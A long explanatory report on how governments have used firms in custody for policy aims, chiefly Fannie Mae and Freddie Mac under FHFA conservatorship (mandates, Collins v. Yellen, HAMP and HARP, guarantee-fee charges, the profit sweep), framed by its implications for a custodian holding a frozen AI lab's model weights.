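# How governments use seized firms for policy goals, and what this implies for a frozen AI lab

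## What is a custodian of a seized firm, and whose interests must it serve?

A custodian of a seized firm is the person or public body that controls a company after a government, regulator or court has taken control from its owners. Its legal title may be conservator, receiver, trustee or state owner. Whatever its title, it takes over the powers of the shareholders, board and managers, so it can sign contracts, hire and dismiss people, sell property, and decide what business the firm does. How it should use those powers depends on its mandate, which is the set of aims given to it by law or by the order appointing it.

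Most mandates direct a custodian to help the firm recover or to close it in an orderly way. But governments have also repurposed firms in custody, meaning they have used them for aims other than the firm's own recovery or closure, such as lowering mortgage payments for households in trouble. The fullest case is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies in federal custody since 2008. An AI lab that a government has ordered to switch off its models could also be repurposed, since the custodian would hold models that other parts of the government might badly want to use.

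### The forms of custody

Conservatorship is meant to preserve a seized firm and keep it operating, while receivership is meant to sell or close it and pay its creditors. *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) likened conservatorship to bankruptcy reorganization, in which a company keeps operating while it restructures its debts. Congress set out both roles for the mortgage companies in one statute, the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*. Under it, a conservator "may" take the steps needed to make the firm sound and carry on its business, but a receiver "shall" place it in liquidation. Appointing a receiver immediately ends any conservatorship and also ends the shareholders' claims on the firm, apart from any payment they receive from the closure.

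A trustee holds property for the benefit of someone else. In a bankruptcy, the trustee serves mainly the creditors and answers to a court. Under temporary state ownership, the government itself takes the shares, usually saying that it will sell them once the crisis has passed. A state owner has no separate beneficiary to answer to, so little prevents it from using the firm for policy goals except the limits that the legislature wrote into the purchase.

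Real cases mix these forms, as the two mortgage companies show. Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 and Freddie Mac in 1970 to support home lending, and both became companies with private shareholders. They buy home loans from lenders, pool them into bonds, and guarantee investors' payments even if borrowers default, which frees the lenders' money for new loans. The Supreme Court recounted in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that their portfolios came to about $5 trillion by 2007, almost half of the American mortgage market, and that in 2008 they lost more than they had earned in the previous 37 years combined. In July 2008 Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) to regulate them and, if necessary, take them over. FHFA's director took them over on September 6 with the consent of both boards, according to FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships*. A day later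 the Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion in return for senior shares with a 10 percent dividend and options to buy up to 79.9 percent of its common stock at a nominal price. The companies' conservator is therefore also their regulator, and the Treasury could become their majority owner. *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (Mueller, 2026) reports that they were still in conservatorship in October 2026, with no release in prospect.

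### Why a working firm is useful

A working firm has staff who know the trade, customers who depend on it, and cash coming in every month, while a closed firm is a collection of assets for sale. A government department that wanted a working firm's reach would have to hire the people, build the systems, and ask the legislature for the money. In 2010 the two mortgage companies owned or guaranteed roughly 30 million home loans, so a change in their rules on late payments reached a large part of the country without the government opening any new offices.

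The money is also easier to get. FHFA pays its own costs from charges on the firms it regulates, more than $311 million in fiscal 2020, rather than from the yearly appropriations that fund most agencies. Congress authorized support for the companies themselves in 2008, but the Treasury and FHFA then enlarged it by amending their own agreements. They doubled the combined commitment to $400 billion in May 2009, and in December the Treasury agreed to supply whatever the companies needed through 2012.

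Using a firm in custody for policy still costs money, and somebody eventually bears that cost. It attracts governments because the cost appears as a smaller profit or a larger loss at the firm instead of in a budget that a department must defend, which changes who has to approve it. By mid-2020, the Treasury had put about $191.5 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and had received just over $301 billion in dividends, according to the Congressional Research Service.

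A custodian of an AI lab would hold a different kind of asset. The lab builds large AI models, and a trained model consists mostly of its weights, billions of stored numbers without which nobody can run it. Training sets those numbers. Computers feed the model examples, measure how far its output is from the wanted result, adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. Running a model uses the weights to calculate an answer to a question, without changing them. Training a leading model occupies a very large number of specialized chips for weeks or months, whereas running a single copy takes a tiny fraction of that computing power. A freeze is an order or decision that bars anyone from running a lab's models or training them further, while the lab or its custodian keeps the weights. A restart is any renewed use of the weights, from study by a few researchers to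 public service or more training. Because weights are files, a frozen model does not rust like an idle factory or lose its customers like a closed bank. A custodian with the files, enough chips and some people who know the software could probably restart it quickly.

### Three duties for one custodian

A custodian's freedom to pursue other aims depends first on the wording of its mandate. Congressman Elijah Cummings had asked FHFA why it would not let the two mortgage companies forgive part of what borrowers owed. In a letter to Cummings, the agency's acting director, Edward DeMarco, named three "principal mandates" that Congress had given it (FHFA, 2012).

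| Duty | Where FHFA found it | Who stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve and conserve the companies' assets and property | The 2008 law that created FHFA | The companies and those who own or fund them |
| Keep money flowing in the housing market | The companies' mission, which custody left unchanged | Lenders and home buyers |
| Maximize assistance for homeowners, considering net present value | The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008 | Borrowers at risk of losing their homes |

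Congress wrote that the conservator "may" act to make the companies sound and to conserve their property. That reads as a grant of power, but FHFA said in its letter that preserving assets was a responsibility. The Supreme Court later read the same words as a limit, requiring that a conservator's actions serve those ends. FHFA cited no separate clause for the duty to the housing market. It reasoned that the companies had the same mission after the seizure as before it, so a conservator who runs them must continue it.

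The duty to help homeowners came from a separate law, the emergency act for the financial crisis, which Congress passed in October 2008, four weeks after the seizure. The provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Assistance to homeowners*, requires FHFA to carry out a plan that seeks to maximize assistance for homeowners. FHFA must also encourage loan servicers, the firms that collect the monthly payments, to use the available programs to minimize foreclosures. The loan changes Congress had in mind include lower interest rates and a reduction of the debt itself. FHFA had 60 days to start and must report to Congress every 30 days on the loans it has changed and the foreclosures that went ahead. Its first report went out on December 2, 2008, according to FHFA's *Conservatorship*. A legislature can thus add an aim to a custodian's mandate after the firm has been seized.

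The phrase about net present value to the taxpayer limits this duty. Net present value is what a stream of future payments is worth today, with later payments counting for less. A payment C due in t years, at a yearly discount rate r, is worth C / (1 + r)^t now, and the value of a loan is the sum of such terms, less any costs. Suppose a foreclosure would bring in $100,000 at once, and easier terms would bring in $6,000 a year for 30 years. At a rate of 4 percent, the easier terms are worth about $103,800 and the custodian should offer them, but at 5 percent they are worth about $92,200 and it should foreclose. A real calculation also requires guesses about how many borrowers will default again and what houses will sell for. The test does constrain the custodian, but a custodian who chooses the assumptions has some influence over the result. The test also measures value to the taxpayer, which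 is not quite the same as value to the firm.

The duties often agree. A borrower who keeps paying on easier terms may cost the companies less than an empty house, and fewer foreclosures steady the market. The duties conflict when helping borrowers costs more than it saves, or when supporting the market requires loans that a cautious lender would refuse. Congress did not rank the duties for such cases. It said only that the homeowner provision does not supersede the custodian's other duties, which leaves FHFA to weigh them.

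### *Collins v. Yellen* and the words "or the Agency"

The Supreme Court settled how far that weighing may go against the firm. In August 2012, FHFA and the Treasury replaced the companies' fixed dividend to the government with a quarterly payment of nearly all their net worth, known as the profit sweep. Shareholders sued in 2016, arguing that a transfer this large exceeded FHFA's authority as conservator.

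They had to overcome a clause that forbids courts to restrain FHFA's exercise of its powers as conservator or receiver. The Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' shared reading that the clause protects FHFA only when it acts within those powers. So the case depended on whether a conservator could lawfully agree to the sweep.

The Court said that a conservator's mission is ordinarily to rehabilitate the firm, and that FHFA shares this mission. But the statute also allows FHFA to take any authorized action that it determines to be in the best interests of the firm "or the Agency". The Court concluded from the word "or" that FHFA may choose a path of recovery that is not the best one for the company, provided that it benefits the agency and, "by extension, the public it serves". By 2012 the companies had been borrowing from the Treasury to pay the dividends they owed it. FHFA could reasonably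 have thought that ending this circular borrowing would protect the Treasury's remaining support, and with it everyone who relies on a stable mortgage market. This reasoning defeated the claim, and all nine justices joined this part of the opinion.

The shareholders had replied that the sweep did not serve even the public. They said the companies were about to become profitable and would soon have been able to pay the dividend and build a cushion against losses, so taking all their earnings made them more likely to need Treasury money again. The Court answered that this plan relied on speculative forecasts, and that after three years in which the companies could not cover their dividends, FHFA could choose what it saw as the safer course. The shareholders also proposed paying the dividend in additional stock instead of cash. The Court pointed out that, under the terms of the Treasury's shares,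 this would have raised the dividend rate to 12 percent and left the cash debt unpaid.

Their last argument matters most for repurposing. They said that a company that can never build up capital can never leave custody, and that the sweep was therefore a step toward closure, which is a receiver's job. The Court disagreed, noting that the companies bought at least 11 million mortgages between 2012 and 2016, which did not look like winding down. Yet the same opinion accepts that the sweep, while it lasted, kept the companies from rebuilding their capital, repaying the Treasury and leaving custody. On this reading, a conservator stays within its mandate as long as the firm keeps operating, even if the firm gets no closer to release.

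The ruling has limits. The words "or the Agency" apply only to actions that the statute already authorizes, so FHFA can use them to choose among its powers but not to claim new ones. The Court itself made the step from the Agency's interests to the public's, since the statutory phrase does not mention the public. The justices expressly declined to say whether the sweep was a good or even a sensible decision, and held only that it was FHFA's to make. To justify its actions, a custodian with a broad mandate and protection from lawsuits needs only a reasonable account of how they benefit the public.

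The shareholders did better with their second claim, about who controls FHFA's director. Congress had set a five-year term for the director, whom the president could dismiss only "for cause". The Court held that this violated the separation of powers, following a 2020 decision on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another agency with a single head. The president must be able to remove such an officer at will, including over policy disagreements. The government did not defend the restriction, so the Court appointed a lawyer to do so. He argued, among other things, that a conservator acts in the place of a private company and so exercises no executive power. The Court disagreed, partly because the same three words that widened FHFA's discretion let it put the public's interests ahead of the company's, which helped to bring that discretion under the president's control.

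Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Breyer, dissented on this point. They thought FHFA's power was too limited to require presidential control, since it reaches mainly two companies that the government itself had sponsored, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court* (2021). The shareholders won on this point but gained little at first, because the Court refused to undo the sweep and sent the case back for lower courts to decide whether the restriction on removal had harmed them. President Biden removed the agency's director the day after the ruling.

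When FHFA acts as conservator or receiver, no other federal or state agency may direct or supervise it, so the Treasury cannot give it orders. But that rule does not cover the president. The director no longer has a protected term, so a director who refuses a use that the White House wants must expect that the White House can replace them. The law still sets outer limits, and an official may resist within them, but doing so is riskier than it would be with a protected term.

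### A narrower mandate: the least-cost rule for banks

Congress has written a much tighter mandate for another custodian, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits up to $250,000 and takes over failed banks. Under the U.S. Code, the FDIC may use its powers of financial assistance only when necessary to protect insured deposits, and only by the possible method that costs its insurance fund the least. It must compare the alternatives by present value, using a realistic discount rate, and must document its assumptions and keep the record for at least five years. It may not add to the fund's losses to protect large depositors or other creditors.

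Congress adopted the rule in response to the banking crisis of the 1980s, when regulators often let troubled banks stay open, sometimes with FDIC money, and in many cases the losses grew. Before 1991, the FDIC weighed cost alongside other goals in deciding what to do with a bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The rule made cost decisive. The FDIC still has discretion in estimating costs, but it has only one question to judge, while FHFA has several.

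The 2008 homeowner provision also covers the FDIC. It applies to home loans held by a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the FDIC sets up to carry on a failed bank's business. But Congress had already added a sentence to the FDIC's least-cost rule, under which no other law permits an action the rule prohibits unless that law refers to the rule directly. The homeowner provision does not refer to it, so the FDIC can help borrowers only as far as the least-cost rule allows, whereas FHFA has to balance such help against its other duties.

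The one large exception is for systemic risk. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend it in writing. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must then find that the cheapest course would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. The secretary must notify Congress within three days, federal auditors review the decision, and the FDIC recovers any loss through a special charge on the banking industry. A 2026 law also requires the failed bank's own regulator to report to Congress.

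Officials have nonetheless used the exception six times, five of them in the crisis of 2008 and 2009. None of those five concerned a bank in receivership, and two were programs open to all banks, including healthy ones, although Congress had plainly meant the exception for dealing with failed banks. In 2010 Congress restricted it to receiverships. The sixth use came in March 2023, when the FDIC protected all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, at an estimated cost of $16.7 billion. GAO, the audit office of Congress, warned in its review that such protection can weaken the incentive of banks and depositors to manage risk. The narrow mandate did not stop officials from departing from it in an emergency, but it did force them to declare that they were doing so, get several approvals and charge the cost to someone.

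The rule also draws complaints from people who want the custodian to consider more than cost. In May 2023 the FDIC sold the failed First Republic Bank to JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank. Senators of both parties objected, as Kress recounts in *"Least-Cost" Resolution*. The *Least Cost Exception Act* (2025), a House bill, proposed letting the FDIC pass over the cheapest offer to avoid further concentration among the largest banks. Its sponsors needed an act of Congress because the FDIC's least-cost rule has no wording like "or the Agency" that would let the FDIC pursue this aim on its own.

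## How were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used to modify and refinance mortgages?

In early 2009, six months after seizing the two mortgage companies, the federal government began using them to lower mortgage payments for millions of households through two programs. The Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) changed the terms of existing loans for borrowers who had fallen behind or soon would. The Home Affordable Refinance Program (HARP) let borrowers who were still paying replace an old loan with a new one, usually at a lower interest rate. HAMP's design came largely from IndyMac, a failed California bank that had also been seized.

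### The trial run at IndyMac

On July 11, 2008, the FDIC became conservator of IndyMac Federal Bank, which carried on the business of the failed IndyMac Bank. The new bank collected payments on about 653,000 mortgages. More than 60,000 of them were over 60 days late, in bankruptcy or foreclosure, or otherwise not being paid. IndyMac owned only 7 percent of the mortgages, and other investors, including Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, owned the rest, according to Krimminger's *The Private Sector and Government Response to the Mortgage Foreclosure Crisis* (2009), an FDIC adviser's testimony to Congress.

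The FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, had been calling for large-scale loan modifications since 2007. She argued that most subprime borrowers, those with weak credit, could not afford the higher payments due when their low starting rates expired. Foreclosing on them, she said, would add to a glut of houses and push prices down further. At first she could only urge private servicers to act. The FDIC later gained control of IndyMac's servicer and started modifying loans there in August 2008.

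The FDIC first lowered the interest rate, then lengthened the loan, then deferred part of the debt, stopping once housing costs fell to a set share of the borrower's income, which was 38 percent at first and 31 percent from early 2009. The rate could not go below 3 percent, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *An Overview of the Home Affordable Modification Program*. The FDIC modified a loan only if it expected to recover more than it would by foreclosing, because it had to get the best value it could for the loan's owner. When it announced the program, it promised affordable loans for borrowers and "a higher return" for itself (FDIC 2008).

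The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Loan Modification Program* (2010) reproduces the results up to the end of August 2009. Of the 22,062 completed modifications, 12,230 needed only a lower interest rate. Foreclosing on all the loans would have cost an estimated $3.27 billion and modifying them an estimated $2.47 billion, a gain of $801 million, or about $36,000 a loan. About $564 million of the gain was on loans that IndyMac had packaged into securities for outside investors, so the FDIC itself received much less than $801 million.

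The estimates came from OneWest, the bank that bought IndyMac in March 2009, and they depend on forecasts of how many borrowers would default again. The share of modified loans that had defaulted again was still rising that year. National Mortgage News put it at under 16 percent in May, and it was 22 percent in August. By the end of September, Krimminger testified, a quarter of the modified loans were at least 60 days late or in foreclosure.

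The FDIC promoted the method before the final results were in. In the fall of 2008 it published "Mod in a Box", a guide for other servicers, and proposed a national program to the Treasury. From November it also required buyers of failed banks to modify home loans whenever it was sharing their losses. But it did not require modifications of the roughly 5,500 home loans that it held in receiverships. An official told the Inspector General that one reason was that the FDIC owned them only temporarily. A modified loan pays off over many years, so modification suits a conservator better than a receiver.

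### From the Treasury to the servicer

President Obama announced the national plan on February 18, 2009, and the Treasury issued its guidelines on March 4. The Treasury wrote the rules for the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) but hired Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as its financial agents to run it (DiVenti, *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, 2009). Fannie Mae administered the program, kept its records and calculated the payments due to each participant. Freddie Mac checked that servicers followed the rules and could visit them unannounced.

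HAMP applied automatically to loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed, because servicers already had to follow the companies' instructions. Fannie Mae told its servicers to consider HAMP before any other remedy for borrowers who were at risk of foreclosure and could not refinance. For other loans, servicers joined voluntarily by signing a contract with Fannie Mae, which acted for the Treasury. They then had to consider every eligible loan unless their agreement with the loan's owner forbade it. By August 2009, 38 servicers had signed. Together with the 2,300 that serviced the two companies' loans, they covered more than 85 percent of the mortgage market.

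The Treasury had to work by contract and agreement because it could not give orders to FHFA or the companies. *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015) recounts that Timothy Geithner, Treasury secretary at the time, later wrote that he was amazed at how little authority he had over firms that depended on the Treasury's money. FHFA cooperated, as it had its own legal duty to help homeowners. As conservator, it directed the companies to focus on supporting the mortgage market, limiting their losses from late loans and keeping struggling borrowers in their homes. As regulator, it let modifications under the Treasury's plan count toward the companies' housing goals, according to Fannie Mae (2023). These goals are yearly targets for financing homes for poorer households and neglected areas.

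The Treasury offered servicers money because they had to do far more work than usual for each late borrower. It also paid borrowers to keep up their new payments and compensated some of the loans' owners. The table combines the terms in the Treasury Department's *Introduction of the Home Affordable Modification Program* (2009), the directive for loans that the two companies neither owned nor guaranteed, with those in *Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) Compensation* (2009).

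| Recipient | Payment | Main condition | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicer | $1,000 once, plus $500 if the borrower had not yet fallen behind | Borrower completes a trial period | Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac on its own loans, the Treasury on others |
| Servicer | Up to $1,000 a year for three years | Housing payment falls by at least 6 percent and borrower keeps paying | Same |
| Borrower | Up to $1,000 a year off the debt for five years | Same | Same |
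| Owner of the loan | Half the cost of lowering the payment from 38 to 31 percent of income, for up to five years | Borrower keeps paying | The Treasury, and only on loans outside the two companies |
| Owner of the loan | $1,500 once | Borrower had not yet fallen behind, and payment falls by at least 6 percent | The Treasury, and only on loans outside the two companies |

The Treasury helped private investors cover the cost of lowering a borrower's payment, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bore the full cost on their own loans. They also paid up to $9,500 a loan to the servicer and the borrower. These expenses added to losses that the Treasury was already covering, so the taxpayer probably paid in either case. But the money for the companies' loans came from the rescue agreements instead of the budget for helping homeowners.

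### How HAMP set a new payment

To qualify, borrowers had to live in the home, have taken out the loan before 2009, and show financial hardship. The balance on a single-family house could not exceed $729,750. Their housing costs (the loan payment plus property tax, home insurance and any association fees) also had to exceed 31 percent of their income before tax. The servicer then worked through four steps in order and stopped when housing costs fell to 31 percent.

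1. Add unpaid interest, and any taxes and insurance the servicer had paid for the borrower, to the debt.
2. Lower the interest rate by an eighth of a percentage point at a time, to no less than 2 percent.
3. Lengthen the loan to as much as 480 months, or 40 years.
4. Defer part of the debt. The borrower pays no interest on this part and owes it when they sell the home, pay off the rest of the loan or reach the end of the term.

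The monthly payment on a loan of P dollars, at a monthly interest rate r over n months, is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). For example, a borrower earns $5,000 a month, spends $350 of it on property tax and insurance, and owes $240,000 at 6.5 percent with 324 months to go. The loan payment is about $1,573. With the $350, housing costs take up 38.5 percent of income. The target for all housing costs is 31 percent, or $1,550, which leaves $1,200 for the loan.

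Lowering the rate is enough for this borrower. The payment would be about $1,212 at 4 percent, slightly above the target, and about $1,196 at 3.875 percent, which meets it. The directive told servicers to get as close to 31 percent as possible without going below it, so a strict servicer might have stopped at 4 percent and lengthened the loan by about six months instead. Either way, the borrower saves more than $370 a month.

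If the same borrower owed $320,000, even the minimum rate of 2 percent would leave a payment of about $1,279. The servicer would then take the third step and lengthen the loan from 324 to about 353 months to bring the payment down to $1,200. At 2 percent over the full 480 months, $1,200 a month can repay about $396,000. If the borrower owed $420,000, the servicer would also need the fourth step, deferring about $24,000.

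The low rate lasted five years. After that it rose by up to one percentage point a year until it reached the market rate at the time of the modification, which averaged about 5 percent in 2009. For the borrower who owed $240,000, the payment would rise from $1,196 to about $1,312 in the sixth year and $1,326 from the seventh, still well below the original $1,573. Servicers could offer borrowers better terms, for example by never raising the rate or by forgiving debt, but the Treasury required neither.

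### Deciding whether a modification was worth it

Before offering new terms, the servicer had to compare the net present value of the loan with and without a modification. Both values depend on what the borrower does next. If q is the chance that the borrower defaults again after a modification, and c is the chance that they catch up without one, the comparison is roughly:

- Value if modified = (1 − q) × (value of the new payments) + q × (value recovered after a second default)
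- Value if left alone = c × (value of the old payments) + (1 − c) × (value recovered by foreclosing now)

For the $240,000 loan, the new payments are worth about $228,500 and the old ones about $279,400, at a 5 percent discount rate and ignoring early repayment. Suppose that foreclosing now would recover $150,000, but foreclosing after a second default would recover only $130,000 because the house may lose value in the meantime. With a 40 percent chance of a second default, the modified loan is worth about $189,100. If the borrower has a 20 percent chance of catching up without help, the unmodified loan is worth about $175,900, so the servicer should modify it. If that chance is 40 percent, the unmodified loan is worth about $201,800, and modifying it would give money to someone who might well have paid anyway.

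If the test favored modifying a loan, the servicer had to offer the modification. If it did not, the servicer could still modify the loan, but needed the investor's express permission if an investor owned it. Fannie Mae built the software for the test. Servicers that handled at least $40 billion of loans could replace the software's assumptions about defaults with estimates from their own records.

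The Treasury's payments also made modification more attractive to private owners. In the example, the Treasury would pay half of the $350 difference between 38 and 31 percent of income, which is $175 a month, or up to $10,500 over five years. Fannie Mae would have received nothing for the same loan.

### Refinancing borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth

HAMP did not help borrowers who could keep up their payments but were stuck with a high interest rate. Such borrowers would usually refinance when interest rates fell, as rates did in late 2008. But by law Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may buy a loan for more than 80 percent of a home's value only if it has extra protection, usually mortgage insurance, which covers part of the loss if the borrower defaults. Falling home prices had pushed many loans above 80 percent, and insurers were turning those borrowers away. By the end of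 2009, about 11.3 million mortgages, or 24 percent, exceeded the home's value, according to a figure that Frame and colleagues cite.

Suppose a family owes $240,000 on a house worth $300,000, so the loan is 80 percent of the house's value. If the price drops to $200,000, the loan is 120 percent of the value, and the family can no longer refinance even if it has never missed a payment. It keeps paying $1,573 a month at 6.5 percent, although a new 30-year loan at 5 percent would cost about $1,288.

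The two companies already guaranteed many of these loans, so refinancing them did not add the kind of new risk that would justify this obstacle. The companies would bear the loss if the family defaulted on the old loan, and a lower payment made default less likely. HARP therefore waived the usual insurance requirement for loans the companies already owned or guaranteed, so the new loan needed no more insurance than the old one had. Borrowers needed a good payment record, and the new loan had to lower their payment or give them more stable terms, such as a fixed rate instead of one that could rise. In April 2009, the new loan could be at most 105 percent of the home's current value. FHFA raised the limit to 125 percent in July, which was high enough to include the family in the example.

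DiVenti reported that HARP could help up to five million homeowners. Under the Treasury Department's March 2009 guidelines, the program was due to end in June 2010. FHFA extended it, but by the end of August 2011 fewer than 900,000 borrowers had refinanced through it.

One reason was that the companies were making lenders buy back flawed loans. A lender that sells them a loan promises that it meets their standards, and if they later find a flaw, they can return the loan. They did not have to show that the flaw had caused the default. Frame and colleagues describe how the companies enforced these promises aggressively in conservatorship, and Fannie Mae estimated that it had returned 3.7 percent of the single-family loans it acquired from 2005 to 2008. This helped the companies recover money, but it also made lenders more cautious, and few wanted to make a new loan for 120 percent of a house's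 value.

In October 2011, FHFA announced changes to address this. It released lenders from many of their usual promises on HARP loans and removed the 125 percent limit for new fixed-rate loans. It also reduced or dropped some fees and let lenders replace many appraisals with automated estimates of a home's value. Nearly 1.1 million borrowers refinanced through HARP in 2012, about as many as in the previous three years combined. FHFA extended the program several more times, and almost 3.5 million borrowers had used it by the time it closed at the end of 2018.

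### What the programs achieved

HAMP started badly. Servicers could put borrowers on a trial plan, normally three months of reduced payments, before checking their income. Many borrowers then failed to produce the documents for a permanent modification. HousingWire reported that by late 2009 servicers had started 759,058 trials but made only 31,382 modifications permanent. The FDIC had asked for less paperwork at IndyMac, and Krimminger warned that HAMP's requirements could delay even borrowers who were making their trial payments. From June 2010, the Treasury told servicers to verify income before starting a trial. Servicers eventually canceled 801,225 trials, 673,920 of which had begun before the change.

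Servicers began about 2.54 million trial modifications and 1.74 million permanent ones under HAMP, according to the final figures in the Treasury Department's *Making Home Affordable Program Performance Report through the Fourth Quarter 2017* (2018). The program originally aimed to help three to four million homeowners. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's own loans accounted for 650,024 of the permanent modifications by the end of 2015, according to DS News (2016).

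Modifications under the original version of HAMP lowered the median monthly housing payment from $1,378 to $811. Almost 96 percent of them lowered the interest rate, about 60 percent extended the term and 31 percent deferred debt. But of the modifications old enough to measure, 24 percent had ended within two years because the borrower missed three payments, and 41 percent within five. The first group, from 2009, did worst, with 48 percent failing within five years, compared with 33 percent of those from 2012. DS News (2015) reported that about 31 percent of permanent modifications of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans had defaulted by May 2015.

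Some borrowers kept their homes even after dropping out of HAMP or being rejected. Only about a quarter of those who dropped out went on to foreclosure proceedings, and 58 percent of those whom servicers turned down or removed from trials got a different modification or resolved the problem in some other way. A count of modifications therefore overstates the number of homes that HAMP saved.

Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Intervention in Debt Renegotiation*, tried to isolate HAMP's effect by comparing loans on owner-occupied homes, which it covered, with loans on investment properties, which it initially did not. They found that HAMP increased modifications and prevented a substantial number of foreclosures. But it reached only about a third of the households the government intended to reach, largely because a few big servicers modified far fewer loans than others did, which the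 researchers attributed more to differences between the servicers than between their borrowers. So even with uniform rules and payments, the program's results depended on how well each servicer could handle the work.

Borrowers who got larger payment cuts defaulted less often. After two years, 15 percent of borrowers whose payments fell by more than half had dropped out, compared with nearly 38 percent of those whose payments fell by a fifth or less. Borrowers who got large cuts may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the cuts caused the difference.

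In *Liquidity versus Wealth in Household Debt Obligations*, Ganong and Noel (2020) compared borrowers just on either side of eligibility cutoffs, who were otherwise much alike. Some ended up with similar monthly payments but very different debts, because the owners of some loans had forgiven tens of thousands of dollars. Among borrowers who still owed more than their homes were worth, this forgiveness had no significant effect on default. Lengthening a loan, which lowers the monthly payment but leaves the long-run cost about the same, reduced defaults substantially. The most effective help can therefore also be among the cheapest for the loan's owner.

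*Mortgage Refinancing, Consumer Spending, and Competition* (Agarwal et al., 2023) uses HARP's eligibility rules to compare borrowers who qualified with similar ones who did not. Refinancing rose markedly among those who qualified. Their interest rates fell by about 1.4 percentage points on average, saving them around $3,000 a year, and they spent more on goods such as cars. Areas with more eligible borrowers had fewer foreclosures and a faster recovery in house prices. But weak competition among lenders reduced both the number of borrowers who refinanced and their savings by an estimated 10 to 20 percent.

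### How far was this repurposing?

Much of this work helped the companies recover, because they avoided a loss each time they prevented a default on a loan they guaranteed. Fannie Mae (2010) presented modifications to its investors as a way to reduce credit losses, and reported starting 333,300 HAMP trials on its own loans in 2009. The net present value test was meant to screen out modifications that would lose money, though this depended on its assumptions being sound. The FDIC chose similar terms at IndyMac, where it was obliged to get the best value for the loans, which also suggests that modifications could reduce losses.

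The case that HARP was good business is even stronger. The companies took on little new risk by refinancing loans they already guaranteed, and Frame and colleagues cite three studies in which lower interest rates reduced defaults. The companies did lose some interest income on loans and bonds in their own portfolios when borrowers paid off old loans early. They also gave up part of their right to return flawed loans to lenders, but that right was probably worth little on these loans, because borrowers who had kept paying through the crisis were unlikely to default and expose a flaw.

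In other respects the government asked the companies to do more than their own interests required. It set one target, 31 percent, for borrowers in very different circumstances, and it had the companies pay servicers and borrowers on terms the Treasury set. A private owner might have made many of the same modifications, but it could have picked only the profitable ones and tried cheaper terms first. The available figures do not show how much the companies gained or lost overall compared with that approach.

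The government's use of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for policy was clearest in their work on loans that neither owned or guaranteed. Fannie Mae ran a call center and weekly conference calls for other servicers, trained their staff and assigned its own employees to work with them. It had also agreed to take on other tasks at the Treasury's direction. The companies may have benefited indirectly, because foreclosures lower the price of nearby houses and they had guaranteed loans in almost every neighborhood. But a mortgage company trying to recover from enormous losses would have been very unlikely to volunteer to run a national program for its competitors' loans.

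Frame and colleagues make the opposite criticism of the custody. They think the companies should have done more for the wider economy, and that FHFA's concern for the companies' finances stood in the way. They cite the loans returned to lenders, and the fact that FHFA kept the companies out of a later version of HAMP that forgave debt. FHFA was most willing to use the companies for housing policy when it could also defend the policy as a way to reduce their losses.

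## What other government aims have the two mortgage companies served, and why are they still in custody?

The government's later uses of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are harder for FHFA to defend as ways to limit the companies' losses than HAMP and HARP were. Since 2011 the government has used them to raise money for unrelated laws, to earn more than $100 billion beyond what it put in, and to try to lower mortgage rates in an election year. Over the same period, officials have repeatedly put off the decisions that would end the custody.

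### A charge on home loans to pay for other laws

In December 2011 Congress used the guarantee fee, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge for covering investors' losses when borrowers default, to pay for extending a temporary payroll tax cut. The Temporary Payroll Tax Cut Continuation Act made the companies raise this fee by at least 0.10 percentage points on average. Lenders pass the increase on through the interest rate, so a borrower with a $200,000 loan pays about $200 more a year.

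The companies keep none of this money. Fannie Mae's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter shows that it owed the Treasury $851 million from the charge for those three months, or about $3.4 billion a year. At 0.10 percentage points, that implies the charge covers about $3.4 trillion of loans, nearly all of the roughly $3.6 trillion of single-family loans that Fannie Mae guarantees. The charge applies to every loan the company has acquired since April 2012.

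An ordinary guarantee fee covers expected losses, running costs and a return on capital, according to Fannie Mae's *2025 Form 10-K*. The extra charge covers none of these, so it is in effect a tax on mortgages, and the two companies collect it. The payroll tax cut expired at the end of 2012, but Congress found a new use for the charge in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, which extended it to October 2032.

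Congress could have done this without custody, because it can tax private companies too. A separate law already makes Fannie Mae pay into affordable-housing funds ($171 million in March 2026). But custody left nobody inside the companies with both the standing and the motive to fight the charge. FHFA has suspended shareholders' meetings, and the directors owe their duties of care and loyalty only to FHFA.

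### Sending the profits to the Treasury

The 2012 profit sweep brought in far more. The Treasury had received $301 billion in dividends by mid-2020, though that total includes the fixed 10 percent dividends from before the sweep.

The table compares the two formulas using Fannie Mae's profits in 2024 and 2025 and a hypothetical bad year. It ignores the small reserve that the sweep let the company keep. The Treasury's original senior shares in the company have a stated value of $120.8 billion, so a 10 percent dividend would be about $12.1 billion a year.

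| Profit for the year | Under the fixed dividend | Under the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (invented) | Pays $12.1 billion and has to find $7.1 billion of it elsewhere | Pays $5 billion |
| $14.4 billion (2025) | Pays $12.1 billion and keeps $2.3 billion | Pays $14.4 billion |
| $17.0 billion (2024) | Pays $12.1 billion and keeps $4.9 billion | Pays $17.0 billion |

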